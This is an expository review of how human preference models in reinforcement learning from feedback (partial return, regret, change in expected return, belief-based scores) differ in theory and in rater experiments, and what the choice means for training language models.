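- The state value V*(s) is the total reward an agent can expect from situation s onwards if it always acts in the best way.
- The action value Q*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a and then always acts in the best way.
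- The optimal advantage A*(s, a) is Q*(s, a) − V*(s). It is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

The regret of a single step is the negative of its advantage, and the regret of a segment is the sum over its steps:

regret(σ) = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

The rest of the procedure stays the same, except that less regret is better, so the probability that a rater prefers σ₁ becomes

P = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

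If every action has a certain result, Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is just the reward for the step plus the value of the next situation. The regret of a step is then V*(sₜ) − rₜ − V*(sₜ₊₁). When we add up the steps, the value of every situation in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

regret(σ) = V*(start) − [Σr(σ) + V*(end)]

Regret therefore includes the partial return but also takes account of where the segment begins and ends.

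Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid on which every step costs 1 point until the agent reaches its goal. They compare two segments of two steps, one with only good moves and one with only bad moves. Suppose that both start five steps from the goal, so the value of the start is −5, and that one path leads straight towards the goal and the other straight away from it:

| Path | Partial return | Value of the end | Regret |
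|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

Both paths lose 2 points, so the partial return model predicts an even split. Each step in the wrong direction has a regret of 2, one point for the step and one for the step needed to undo it. The paths' total regret therefore differs by 4, and the regret model gives the path towards the goal a 98% chance of being preferred.

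The two models can also make opposite predictions. In another example from the paper, one car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. A second car is about to crash when its clip begins, but escapes with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because it has not hit anything yet, while the second has less regret because its driver did the best thing possible in a bad situation.

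The two models predict the same preferences if each action has only one possible result and both segments start in the same situation and run to the end of the task. The value of the starting situation is then the same for both segments and cancels out, and the value of the end is zero because no more reward can follow. So when chance plays no part, researchers need people's comparisons of short clips to tell the models apart, because comparisons of complete attempts at the same task fit both equally well.

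The regret model requires more skill from raters and more computation. Raters have to recognise good decisions, which is harder in a field they know little about. Calculating regret requires V* and Q* for each candidate reward function, so in principle the computer has to solve the task again whenever r changes. Knox and colleagues use an approximation that avoids this.

### What perfect data could reveal

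Suppose raters followed one of these models exactly and compared every possible pair of segments infinitely many times. Knox and colleagues call the model identifiable if a developer could always work out from the raters' answers how the agent should behave. The developer only needs to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the raters' own.

The coin example comes from their proof that the partial return model fails this test when raters make no errors. With its prize of 11, the risky action is the better choice. If the prize were only 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 on average, and the safe action, which pays 0, would be better. Error-free raters would rank the three possible segments as follows:

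| Prize | Best action | Ranking by partial return | Ranking by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Risky | Win, then safe, then loss | Win and loss tied, then safe |
| 9 | Safe | Win, then safe, then loss | Safe, then win and loss tied |

Under the partial return model, the answers are the same for both prizes, so no amount of data can show which action is best. Under the regret model, the ranking reverses when the best action changes.

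Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory helps to explain the difference. Someone who ranks 11 above 0 and 0 above −10 has told us only their order. To learn whether the prize makes up for the possible loss, we need to know what she thinks of the gamble. A rater who judges by regret tells us this even when she sees only one result, because she is judging the decision to gamble.

Raters' errors can supply the missing information if they follow the logistic formula. They would then choose the safe segment over the winning one about 2 times in 100,000 if the prize is 11, and about 12 times in 100,000 if it is 9. A developer with enough data could tell these rates apart, but Knox and colleagues consider it undesirable for a method to depend on people making mistakes in one precise pattern.

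A second proof does not involve chance. For example, suppose an agent can finish a task by taking an exit that loses 10 points or a detour of two steps that lose 4 points each. The detour is better because it loses 8 points in total. If each step lost 6 points instead, the detour would lose 12 and the exit would be better. Error-free raters who compare single steps by reward rank a detour step above the exit in both cases, so we can't tell from their answers which route is better.

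In one case, errors do not help at all. If we subtract 3 points from every step in the version with the smaller detour penalty, the exit totals −13 points and the detour −14, so the exit becomes the better route. But a detour step is still 6 points better than the exit. Adding a constant to every reward changes the sums of two equally long segments by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. The old and new reward functions therefore fit any set of answers equally well, however many errors the raters make.

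The subtraction does change the regret of each choice. Before it, taking the exit has a regret of 2 and starting the detour has a regret of 0. Afterwards, taking the exit has a regret of 0 and starting the detour has a regret of 1, so raters who judge by regret would reverse their answer.

This problem arises only in tasks that can take different numbers of steps, because otherwise the constant affects every route equally. On the grid, if the reward per step changed from −1 to +1, the best policy would be to avoid the goal instead of reaching it quickly. Christiano and colleagues noted that their method does not determine the level of the rewards, and adjusted the learned rewards to average zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks, such as stopping when a robot falls over, because these could give the agent clues about its goal. Knox and colleagues suggest that the identifiability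 problem may partly explain why researchers often fix the length of a task.

If raters compare single steps by reward, their answers also cannot show how patient an agent should be. Developers often multiply a reward by a discount factor for each step of delay. An agent that can have 1 point now or 2 points one step later should wait if the factor is 0.9 but not if it is 0.4. A single step contains no delayed reward, so the factor does not affect raters' answers. This matters in practice because the best-known applications to language models use segments of one step.

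The regret model is identifiable in all these cases. If a reward function perfectly fits infinite data, it reproduces every choice probability, so it ranks all segments by regret in the same order as the raters' own reward function. The lowest possible regret is zero, which a segment has only if every decision in it is optimal. The top-ranked segments therefore show which actions are best in each situation, and since they are the same under both reward functions, so are the best policies. This holds even if raters make errors, as long as they choose the segment with less regret more than half the time and split evenly when the regrets are equal.

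The proof assumes that raters judge by regret. Identifiability is therefore a reason to want them to judge this way, but not evidence that they do. If they do not, the regret model can mislead a developer. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes an agent in a good state that can stay there for a slightly negative reward or move to a bad state for zero reward. Every step in the bad state then gives a reward of −1. A rater who compares single steps by reward favours the move, because zero is the higher reward. A developer who interprets her answer as a judgement about regret will conclude that moving is the best decision and train the agent to go to the bad state.

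### Keeping luck in the score

When actions have uncertain results, the short formula for regret no longer measures decision quality, because it counts good luck as a good decision. Knox and colleagues avoid this by using Q*, which averages over everything that chance might do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reverse the sign of the short formula and treat it as a separate model:

change in expected return = Σr(σ) + V*(end) − V*(start)

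They illustrate it with a delivery vehicle that pays 1 point per move and earns 50 at its destination. If it enters a tunnel, it comes out of another one at random, and hitting a sheep at one of the exits costs 50 points and ends the trip. Suppose that the vehicle is ten moves from its destination, so its situation is worth 40. Suppose also that the tunnel has two equally likely exits, one with the sheep and one that is two moves from the destination. The three models then score a single move as follows:

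| Move | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move along the road | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tunnel, good exit | −1 | 42 | +7 |
| Tunnel, sheep | −51 | 42 | −91 |

Entering the tunnel is a very bad decision, because it is worth −2 on average and the road is worth 40. The regret model penalises it by 42 points whatever happens. The lucky trip through the tunnel has the best change in expected return of the three, because it brings the vehicle close to its destination. The partial return model leaves out this progress and predicts that people will split evenly between the lucky trip and the move along the road.

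Knox and colleagues observed that such a score seems to suit raters who judge by results. Outcome bias is a reason to expect many raters to do so, at least in part.

### What the rater believes

A rater who misunderstands the environment cannot correctly calculate either regret or change in expected return. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot that has to reach a treasure on a grid. A rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure, so she approves when it moves left. A developer who assumes that she judges by regret and knows the true layout can explain her approval only by supposing that she values the left edge for its own sake, and a robot trained on the learned reward function will go there.

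Marklund and Van Roy's solution is the bootstrapped return, Σr(σ) + V(end), where r is the reward at each step of the segment and V is the rater's own estimate, even if wrong, of what will follow. The computer learns r and V together, so a rater's mistake about the environment goes into V and doesn't distort r. This also separates goals from the means of achieving them. A chess rater may favour segments in which the opponent loses the queen, but only because she expects this to lead to a win, so the agent should learn to value the win. In a simulation, they recovered the same reward function from two artificial raters who shared a goal but disagreed about whether a grid wrapped around. An accurate result took about 15,000 comparisons, although the grid had only 25 squares. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same kind of score.

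A rater can also understand the environment perfectly and still doubt the agent's ability. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) compares a short road along the edge of a cliff with a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a mediocre driver may go over the edge, on that stretch or later.

Their belief-based model therefore replaces the best policy with the policy b that the rater expects the agent to follow after training. The advantage of an action becomes Aᵇ(s, a) = Qᵇ(s, a) − Vᵇ(s), where Qᵇ and Vᵇ are the values of acting as b would from then on. Without discounting or a scaling factor, the probability that a rater prefers σ₁ is

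P = logistic(ΣAᵇ(σ₁) − ΣAᵇ(σ₂))

This is the same as the regret model if the rater expects perfect behaviour. Otherwise, her preference can reverse. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one leads to a choice between a move that gains 10 and a move that loses 10. A perfect agent would always choose the winning move, so the safe action has a regret of 10 and the risky one has none. But if the rater expects the agent to choose the losing move 60% of the time, she values the risky action at −2 and prefers the safe one.

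According to Dandekar and colleagues, raters should assume perfect behaviour if they can give unlimited, error-free answers and the agent can learn any policy. With limited data or a limited agent, that assumption can lead the agent to take the cliff road and crash. They define ideal beliefs as those that would lead raters to give the answers that train the best agent from the available comparisons. This is a theoretical standard, and they do not propose calculating it in practice.

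*SP3O* also drops the assumption that raters know the best policy. In its model, raters add up the rewards in a segment and estimate how well the agent they are watching would do from the last step onwards. This is easier than imagining perfect play, because raters can extrapolate from what they have just seen.

### Why the regret preference model is not regret theory

The regret preference model has little in common with Loomes and Sugden's regret theory except the name. In the dice gambles from the first section, A, B and C each pay 5 on average, so choosing any one of them over another has zero regret in the machine-learning sense. The model therefore predicts an even split in every comparison, whereas regret theory predicts a cycle of preferences.

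The same reasoning applies to any two actions available in the same situation. The situation's value is the same for both and cancels out, so the difference in regret is the difference in expected return. If rewards measure utility, the regret preference model therefore ranks those actions as expected utility theory does, with random errors added. It cannot produce a pairing effect, because the formula does not depend on which outcomes of the two actions would occur together.

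The regret model also cannot produce cyclical preferences, because it places every segment on a single scale. If σ₁ has less regret than σ₂, and σ₂ has less than σ₃, then σ₁ has less than σ₃. The gaps between segments also add up exactly. If the regrets are 0, 1 and 2, the first segment leads the second by 1 and the second leads the third by 1, so the first leads the third by 2. The model therefore cannot represent regret aversion.

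Raters who make random errors will sometimes give cyclical answers. Under the logistic formula, if their errors are independent, cycles in both directions are equally likely. An excess in one direction, like the one Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found in people's choices between gambles, would therefore be evidence against every model in this section, since each of them gives a segment a score of its own.

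Rejected alternatives matter in the regret preference model when two segments start in different situations. Suppose one agent takes 5 points when 5 was the most it could get, and another takes 8 when it could have had 10. The second has the higher partial return, but the first has less regret (0 against 2), so under the model people are more likely to prefer the first. This resembles the everyday idea of a missed opportunity, but when chance is involved, the benchmark is what the best decision would have yielded on average, not on that occasion. The score is the same whether or not anyone finds out the forgone outcome. One mistake that loses 4 points counts the same as four mistakes that lose 1 each.

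In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue for a regret model partly on the basis of psychological research showing that people compare what happened with what might have happened. Their score is V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a), where μ is the policy that produced the text. It measures how far an action followed by μ's usual behaviour falls short of the best policy. Because the score contains no forgone outcome, it is less closely connected to the psychological research than they suggest.

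They also describe a decision that happens to pay more than another but could easily have turned out badly, and argue that people often prefer the other one. A rater who reasons this way judges the decision's quality by imagining its other possible results, rather than by comparing it with a forgone outcome. Kim and colleagues' score is based on expected return and doesn't require regret aversion, so the lack of regret aversion in choices between gambles with identical payoffs is not evidence against it.

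## What do raters of an agent's behaviour respond to?

Knox and colleagues tested the partial return model and the regret model on human raters. They taught the raters a delivery game with known payoffs, showed them pairs of short clips from it, and checked which model predicted their preferences better.

### The delivery van

In the game, a van moves one square at a time on a ten-by-ten grid. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road or $2 on brick. A coin on the square gives back $1, and a roadblock costs another $1. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep loses $50, and either one ends the trip. Participants learned these payoffs by driving the van on practice maps, each teaching one or two rules, and then drove two trips on the map used in the study. Their stated goal was to make as much money as possible. The lessons were necessary because calculating a clip's partial return or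 regret requires knowing what each step is worth to the rater.

Bad driving is easy to spot on this map, but the best route is hard to find from most squares. Knox and colleagues designed it this way to test the regret model in realistic conditions, where raters cannot always recognise the best decision.

Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. Of the 143 people who took part, Knox and colleagues excluded 58 who did poorly on questions about the rules and another 35 who had at least once preferred a van that hit a sheep to one that did not. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 preferences. The results therefore describe raters who understood the payoffs, about a third of the participants.

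Knox and colleagues tested whether people respond to the van's start and end positions as well as the reward it collects by comparing pairs of clips with the same difference in reward. In one set of pairs, one van had collected exactly $1 less than the other, and in a second set the difference was $2. For each clip, they measured how much the van's position had improved by subtracting the value of its starting position from the value of its final position. In both sets, people tended to prefer the van whose position had improved more. The correlation was moderate (at least 0.3) and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

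Knox and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted answers that they had not used to fit it. The loss is the average of −log P over people's actual answers, so lower is better. The last column converts each loss into the probability that would produce it if P were the same for every answer:

| Model | Loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
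| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Separate weights for start, reward and end | 0.55 | 58% |

The regret model predicts raters' answers better than the partial return model does, but neither predicts individual answers well. Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. This makes the comparison more informative, but the losses don't show how much the choice of model would matter for ordinary clips.

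The model in the bottom row can reproduce either of the others because it fits the weight of each part of a clip to people's answers. If the weight on reward is 1, the regret model gives the end position a weight of 1 and the start position −1, while the partial return model gives both 0. The fitted weights were 0.94 for the end and −0.53 for the start, so people gave a van's end position nearly as much weight as the regret model does, but its start position only about half as much.

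Raters seem to have given agents some credit for advantages that the agents' own decisions did not create, which is an important departure from the regret model. Suppose two vans each make three perfect moves on ordinary road, but one starts in a position worth $10 more. Both have zero regret and the same partial return, so the regret and partial-return models both predict an even split. But under the fitted weights, the van with the better start has an 80% chance of being preferred.

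A more basic limit is that no move in this game involves chance, so regret is the change in expected return with its sign reversed. The data show that people consider more than the reward in the clip, but cannot show whether people ignore luck.

### Changing what raters see, learn and are asked

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same game to test whether a developer can make people's answers fit a chosen model more closely. They tried to get some groups to judge by partial return and others by regret, and compared each with a control group.

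In the display experiment, some raters saw each clip's score, which is its partial return. Others saw its "opportunity cost", which is its regret, along with the two figures used to calculate it. Nobody told the raters to use these numbers.

In the training experiment, raters learned to work out either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. They practised on pairs of clips with feedback, and in the final questions they had to say which path had the higher figure. In a follow-up experiment, raters had the same lessons but then moved to a new game with different payoffs, in which a spaceship travels to Earth past asteroids and space junk.

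The question experiment changed only the wording of the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to encourage judgements by partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to encourage judgements by regret.

The table shows how often an error-free version of each model predicted people's answers, first in the control group and then in the group that the experiment tried to move towards that model:

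| Experiment | People per group | Partial return model | Regret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Question wording | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All four shifts towards partial return were statistically significant. The shifts towards regret were significant for the display and for training in the same game, but regret training had no measurable effect in the new game, and the question about decision-making produced no measurable shift towards regret.

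The display experiment had the largest groups, but they saw different mixes of clips. One van finished its trip early in about 46% of the pairs for the group that saw scores, 41% for the group that saw regret, and 21% for the control group. Some of the difference between groups could therefore come from the clips rather than the display. The other experiments avoided this problem by using the same pairs for every group.

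In the training experiment, people mostly followed the rule the researchers had just taught them. That is useful to a developer, but it is weak evidence of how people judge without training. Their opinions of the rules are better evidence. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained to judge by the final score rated their rule 6.3 on average, while people trained to judge by the score so far rated theirs 4.2. The second group could apply their rule but often thought it picked the wrong path.

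Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also excluded 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the group trained on partial return, but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret. They replaced most of those excluded from the first two groups with new recruits. The regret lessons may have helped people understand the game itself, which would make their answers easier to predict whatever they thought about regret.

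Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the failure in the new game to fatigue. Raters trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and felt less able to work out the figure they had been taught to use (4.6 against 6.0 on a scale of ability). They still agreed more with the rule they had been taught (6.6 against 4.8). Training may also have had little room to improve the regret model's predictions, since the model already predicted 72.9% of the control group's answers in the new game, close to the 75.4% achieved with training in the old one.

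The control groups are the best guide to what people do without special training. In the bottom three rows of the table, the regret model predicted about 69% to 73% of their answers and the partial return model 54% to 60%. Part of this gap may come from ties, because the partial return model cannot predict which van people will prefer when both collect the same reward.

People may have given these answers without judging decisions. In the training and question experiments, both vans always started from the same square, so the van with less regret was the one with the higher total of money collected and money still to come. Someone who just picked the van that ended closer to the destination would agree with the regret model much of the time, without considering what either van should have done.

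### Random tunnels

Only one of the experiments includes luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added free tunnels with random exits to the delivery map. Entering a tunnel is a good decision far from the destination, where most exits are an improvement, and a bad decision close to it.

Change in expected return is the only measure that reflects the exit, so it should predict raters' answers better if they care about how promising the van's situation has become. Regret should predict their answers better if they care about decisions.

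Each group had ten people. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Change in expected return predicted 67.8% of this group's answers, and regret predicted 65.9%. With at most 500 answers, the difference is about nine answers, too few to favour either model.

Two groups of raters answered reworded questions. One group chose the path that "reflects better decision-making", and the regret model predicted 61.2% of their answers, slightly fewer than in the control group. The other answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up. Change in expected return predicted 69.4% of their answers, slightly more than in the control group. Neither question significantly shifted answers towards its intended model, whether measured by accuracy or by the probability the model gave to people's answers (p = 0.41 for the decision question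 and p = 0.88 for the other).

The only significant effect was unexpected. Answers to the "start with" question fitted the regret model better than the control group's answers did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards regret, but the same group's answers also fitted change in expected return best of the three groups. Elsewhere, they argue that a group whose answers fit every model best may have understood the payoffs better, which seems a likely explanation here. The test compares answers pair by pair, so it does not account for one group of ten people happening to include more careful participants.

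The design also makes the two models hard to tell apart. Their predictions can differ only when a van enters a tunnel, but the percentages cover all pairs, including those where no van does. The map has four tunnels among about a hundred squares. If the clips were mostly three random moves, as in the earlier question experiment, only around a quarter of pairs would include a tunnel.

Bad luck is also cheap in this game. Suppose a van is about to enter a tunnel with two possible exits, one in a position worth 48 points and one no better than where it started. If it comes out of the bad exit, it can step off the tunnel and go back in for 1 point. Writing x for the value of the bad exit gives

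x = −1 + (48 + x) / 2

so x is 46. Entering is worth 47 on average, and bad luck costs the van only 1 point. Stepping away from the tunnel instead would waste 2 points, one for the step and one for the step back. Both models therefore rank even the unlucky trip above stepping away. An experiment can separate them only if luck matters more than the difference between the decisions, and here it often matters less.

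The tunnel experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether raters ignore luck. Asking raters about decision-making did not bring their judgments closer to the regret model, with or without tunnels, which suggests that asking this is not a reliable way to make them judge decisions. But with nine or ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### What raters expect from the driver

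In the delivery game, the researchers calculated each position's value by assuming the agent would drive perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues tested whether raters' judgements depend on how well they expect the agent to drive.

The study used videos from a driving simulator. One group of participants first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake a slower car safely. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. One clip in each pair showed faster driving that could end badly if the car made a mistake, and the other showed more cautious driving. In one pair, the car overtook a slow driver in the first clip and stayed behind him in the other.

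Nothing goes wrong in any of these clips, and all three groups chose from the same set. If people responded only to what happened in a clip, or compared the car's actions with perfect driving, the introductory video should make no difference. In the belief-based model, where raters consider how the agent will actually drive after training, people who have seen the car crashing should favour the cautious clips more.

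The analysis included 46 people per group. People who had seen the crash gave safer answers than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31. Assuming no ties, this means that a randomly chosen person who saw the crash would have a safer average than a randomly chosen person who saw good driving about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video (p = 0.23 for the crash and p = 0.85 for good driving), so we can't tell how much of the difference came from each video.

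The way Dandekar and colleagues selected the data makes this result less certain. They recruited 259 people but kept only 146, because the rest failed checks such as having to strongly prefer normal driving to a crash and be extremely confident about it. They then randomly removed four people from each of two groups to make the groups equal. They also used only answers that people said they were extremely confident in, arguing that unsure answers on online platforms often come from people who are rushing.

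The confidence filter is a problem because the videos may affect confidence as well as preference. Suppose 60% of answers in each group favour the cautious clip, and people who saw good driving are equally confident whichever clip they choose. People who saw the crash might be extremely confident in half of their cautious answers but only a quarter of their others. After filtering, 75% of their answers would favour caution, compared with 60% in the other group, even though the groups had the same preferences. Analysing all the answers would show whether this happened.

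It is also unclear whether the videos worked by changing what people believed about this car. Dandekar and colleagues asked people which skills the car should learn, then had GPT-4 rate the safety of the driving from their replies. The ratings were lower after the crash video, but people may just have been describing what they had seen. Watching a crash could also make people think more about accidents in general. Showing another group a crash by an unrelated car would help separate these explanations.

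If the effect is real, it shows that raters imagine how things could have gone. A successful overtaking manoeuvre looks worse to someone who doubts the driver, even though nothing bad happens on screen. This fits neither the partial return model nor the standard regret model.

### How much does luck count?

People who imagine a crash that did not happen may still blame a driver for one that did, and the outcome-bias experiments suggest that many do. The van and driving studies don't contradict this, but they couldn't test it well. The original delivery game involved no luck, the tunnels involved too little, and every pair in the driving comparison showed legal driving without a crash.

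We can express the disagreement as a single number. Knox and colleagues define the effect of luck on a step as the reward plus the value of the next position, minus what the action was worth on average. Adding this up over a segment gives its total luck, and a rater's score for the segment can then be written as

score = −regret + w × luck

This is the regret model when w is 0 and change in expected return when w is 1, where an unexpected gain of 1 point offsets a mistake that loses 1 point. Outcome bias suggests that w is above 0 for many people. We can't estimate w for clips of an agent from the outcome bias experiments, because participants gave ratings on each experiment's own scale and did not compare two stretches of behaviour.

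Whether a positive w is an error depends on the question. If a developer asks "Which path do you prefer?", a rater can reasonably choose the one that left the van in a better position, even if only by luck. If the developer asks which path reflects better decision-making, letting luck influence the answer is outcome bias. Studies that use the neutral question can therefore show which model fits the answers, but not whether raters can ignore luck when asked to.

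Of the models tested, partial return has the clearest evidence against it. Raters care about where a clip leads, a result found in both the original study's 50 participants and several small control groups. The more specific claim that raters judge decisions has much less support. Raters gave the starting position only half its weight, which suggests that they don't fully separate the quality of a decision from the situation the agent was in.

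### An experiment that could decide between the models

A better test would use a game in which luck has large and lasting effects. Suppose a van can either continue along the road or enter a tunnel that has two equally likely exits and closes behind it, so the van cannot try again. Either move costs $1, so the two clips always have the same partial return.

On one map the tunnel is a good bet. Its exits are in positions worth $50 and $36, so entering is worth $42 on average after the $1 cost, while the road is worth $40. On another map it is a bad bet, because the exits are worth $45 and $33 and entering is worth only $38. Raters compare a van that takes the tunnel with one that stays on the road. The models predict that most of them will prefer:

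| Tunnel and result | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good bet, better exit | Neither | Tunnel | Tunnel |
| Good bet, worse exit | Neither | Tunnel | Road |
| Bad bet, better exit | Neither | Road | Tunnel |
| Bad bet, worse exit | Neither | Road | Road |

The middle two rows separate regret from change in expected return. If raters mostly choose the tunnel after an unlucky good bet and the road after a lucky bad one, they are judging decisions. If they do the opposite, they are judging the van's new situation. Researchers could estimate w from answers in between.

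Each rater should see only one exit for each tunnel, so that she cannot repeat an earlier answer. Another group should see clips that stop at the tunnel entrance, to test whether people can recognise a good bet without seeing the result. If they can't, a preference for the road after an unlucky exit might come from misjudging the odds rather than from outcome bias.

Half of the raters should say which path they prefer, and the other half should say which path reflects better decision-making. All should know that the van will take the best route from wherever it comes out, so that doubts about its driving don't affect their answers. Some could also learn where the tunnel would have led the van that stayed on the road. If this changed their opinion of staying on the road, they would be responding to the forgone outcome, as Baron and Hershey's participants did. None of these models predicts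 that response.

The experiment would need far more than ten people per group. If each person answered one question, it would need about 385 people for each version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%. Asking each person more questions would reduce that number, provided the analysis allowed for differences between people. Researchers should test people's understanding of the rules before showing them any results, then keep every answer from those who pass, however confident they are.

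## What the choice of model changes in training AI systems

Developers have trained capable AI systems without knowing whether raters judge by reward or by regret. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) suggest that this was possible because assuming the wrong model often does little harm.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

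The partial return model scores each step by its reward, while the regret model scores it by its optimal advantage, which is the step's regret with the sign reversed. Both models put their scores into the same logistic formula, so fitting the scores to raters' answers takes the same calculation. If raters judge by regret but the developer assumes partial return, the developer therefore learns advantages, mistakes them for rewards, and trains an agent to maximize their total.

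Treating advantages as rewards is harmless if the advantages are perfectly accurate. A best action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the most an agent can collect from any situation is 0, and only by always taking a best action. In the earlier example, an exit loses 10 points and a detour takes two steps that lose 4 each. The exit has an advantage of −2 and both detour steps have an advantage of 0, so an agent that treats these numbers as rewards correctly takes the detour. The discount factor makes no difference, because no later reward is ever above 0.

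The mistake can speed up training, because the agent learns at once whether a step was good. In simulations on 100 grid tasks, Knox and colleagues found that a standard trial-and-error algorithm learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true rewards. But this training is unnecessary, because the agent could just take the action with the highest advantage in each situation.

The danger is that the learned scores may all be too high or too low by the same amount, which comparisons of equally long segments can't reveal. On the grid where every step loses the agent a point, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. If the learned scores are all 1.5 too high, a step away and a step back total +1, and the agent can collect points forever by walking back and forth. If the scores are all 3 too low, the agent in the other example takes the exit, because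 the exit scores −5 and the detour −6.

Knox and colleagues checked how often this matters in 1,080 simulated runs on very small grids. They compared agents that added up the learned scores with agents that took the highest-scoring action each time. The two kinds of agent performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers had correctly predicted which kind would do better, based on whether an agent could gain points by going round in a loop.

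Their remedy is to let segments continue after the task has ended, with a score of 0 for each further step. For example, a rater might compare three perfect steps in the middle of a task with one perfect final step followed by two steps after the task has ended. Neither segment has any regret, so she is indifferent. If each perfect step scores c, the segments total 3c and c, which match her indifference only when c is 0. In the simulations, adding such segments moved the best score in each situation closer to 0, but not all the way.

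A developer could also correct the level by subtracting each situation's best score from all its scores. Knox and colleagues advise against this because it could change which behaviour is best if the raters had judged by reward. Taking the highest-scoring action has the same weakness. If the exit loses 10 points and each of the two detour steps loses 6, an agent that looks only one step ahead will take the detour and lose 12 points instead of 10. Adding up the scores is therefore safer when a developer doesn't know how raters judge, provided the level is about right.

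### Why single responses fit both models

To train a language model on human feedback, developers usually ask raters to choose between two responses to the same prompt, fit a scoring function to those choices, and train the model to write high-scoring responses. Knox and colleagues list InstructGPT, the original ChatGPT and Llama 2 as examples.

Each segment here has only one step, because the whole response counts as a single action. (The model writes it one token at a time, but the user does not reply in the middle.) If the conversation ends with the response, each segment is a complete attempt at the same task. As with the complete attempts discussed earlier, only the rewards are left in the comparison:

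regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁) = r(s, a₁) − r(s, a₂)

The two models then predict exactly the same answers.

They differ if the conversation continues. Suppose a user makes a vague request. The model can guess what she wants, which earns 6 points and ends the conversation, or ask a question, which earns nothing now but leads to an answer worth 10 on the next turn. With a discount factor of γ, asking is worth 10γ, so it is better when γ is above 0.6.

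A rater who judges by reward prefers the guess, because 6 is more than 0. The usual training procedure then maximizes each response's score and ignores later turns, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0, so the model learns to guess. Knox and colleagues point out that developers have not explained the choice to ignore later turns, and that it contradicts the normal practice of adding up rewards over a whole task.

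A rater who judges by regret and does not discount the next turn assigns a regret of 4 to the guess and 0 to the question. She prefers the question, so it gets the higher score, and the same procedure now trains the model to ask. The developer doesn't have to set γ to 0 or any other value, because the rater has already taken the future into account.

The code is identical under both interpretations, so the success of these language models is not evidence that raters judge by regret. The regret interpretation also does not guarantee good behaviour over several turns, because raters who read one response quickly may not think about where the conversation is heading. In that case, the model will still learn to guess.

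### Training a policy without a reward function

Developers who accept the regret model can skip the reward function. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, do this by giving the agent a bonus for varied behaviour. A number α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy π* then chooses each action with a probability that depends only on its advantage:

π*(a | s) = exp(A*(s, a) / α), so A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

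The logarithm of a probability can therefore replace the advantage in the regret model. Without discounting, this gives

P = logistic(α Σ log π(σ₁) − α Σ log π(σ₂))

where each sum runs over the actions in a segment. The computer adjusts the policy π itself until it fits raters' answers. For example, let α be 1, and suppose the policy gives the two actions in one segment probabilities of 50% and 50%, and those in another 50% and 10%. The products are 0.25 and 0.05, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first segment is 0.25 / 0.30, or 83%.

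This also fixes the level of the scores, because the probabilities of all the actions in a situation must add up to 1. If we added a constant to every logarithm, the probabilities would no longer do so.

Hejna and colleagues proved that the method finds the best policy if it has unlimited answers from raters who follow the regret model with random errors. With limited data, many policies fit equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has rated, so the practical version gives the rejected segment less weight. On simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images, it matched methods that use reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times as fast and used a quarter as many parameters. With more comparisons per segment, it beat them on five of six tasks.

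Hejna and colleagues say that the usual approach rests on "a flawed assumption" about people, and cite the 2022 study by Knox and colleagues. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), which builds on contrastive preference learning, repeats this argument. But repeated citation does not strengthen the 2022 study's human evidence, which came from the small delivery-game experiment.

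In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) accept the regret model but object that contrastive preference learning scores every action as if the agent would act perfectly afterwards. Training data often come from several agents of different ability, and the best destination for a skilled agent may differ from the best one for a clumsy agent. If a learning method treats both agents as perfect, their results appear contradictory, and the method wrongly attributes the contradiction to chance.

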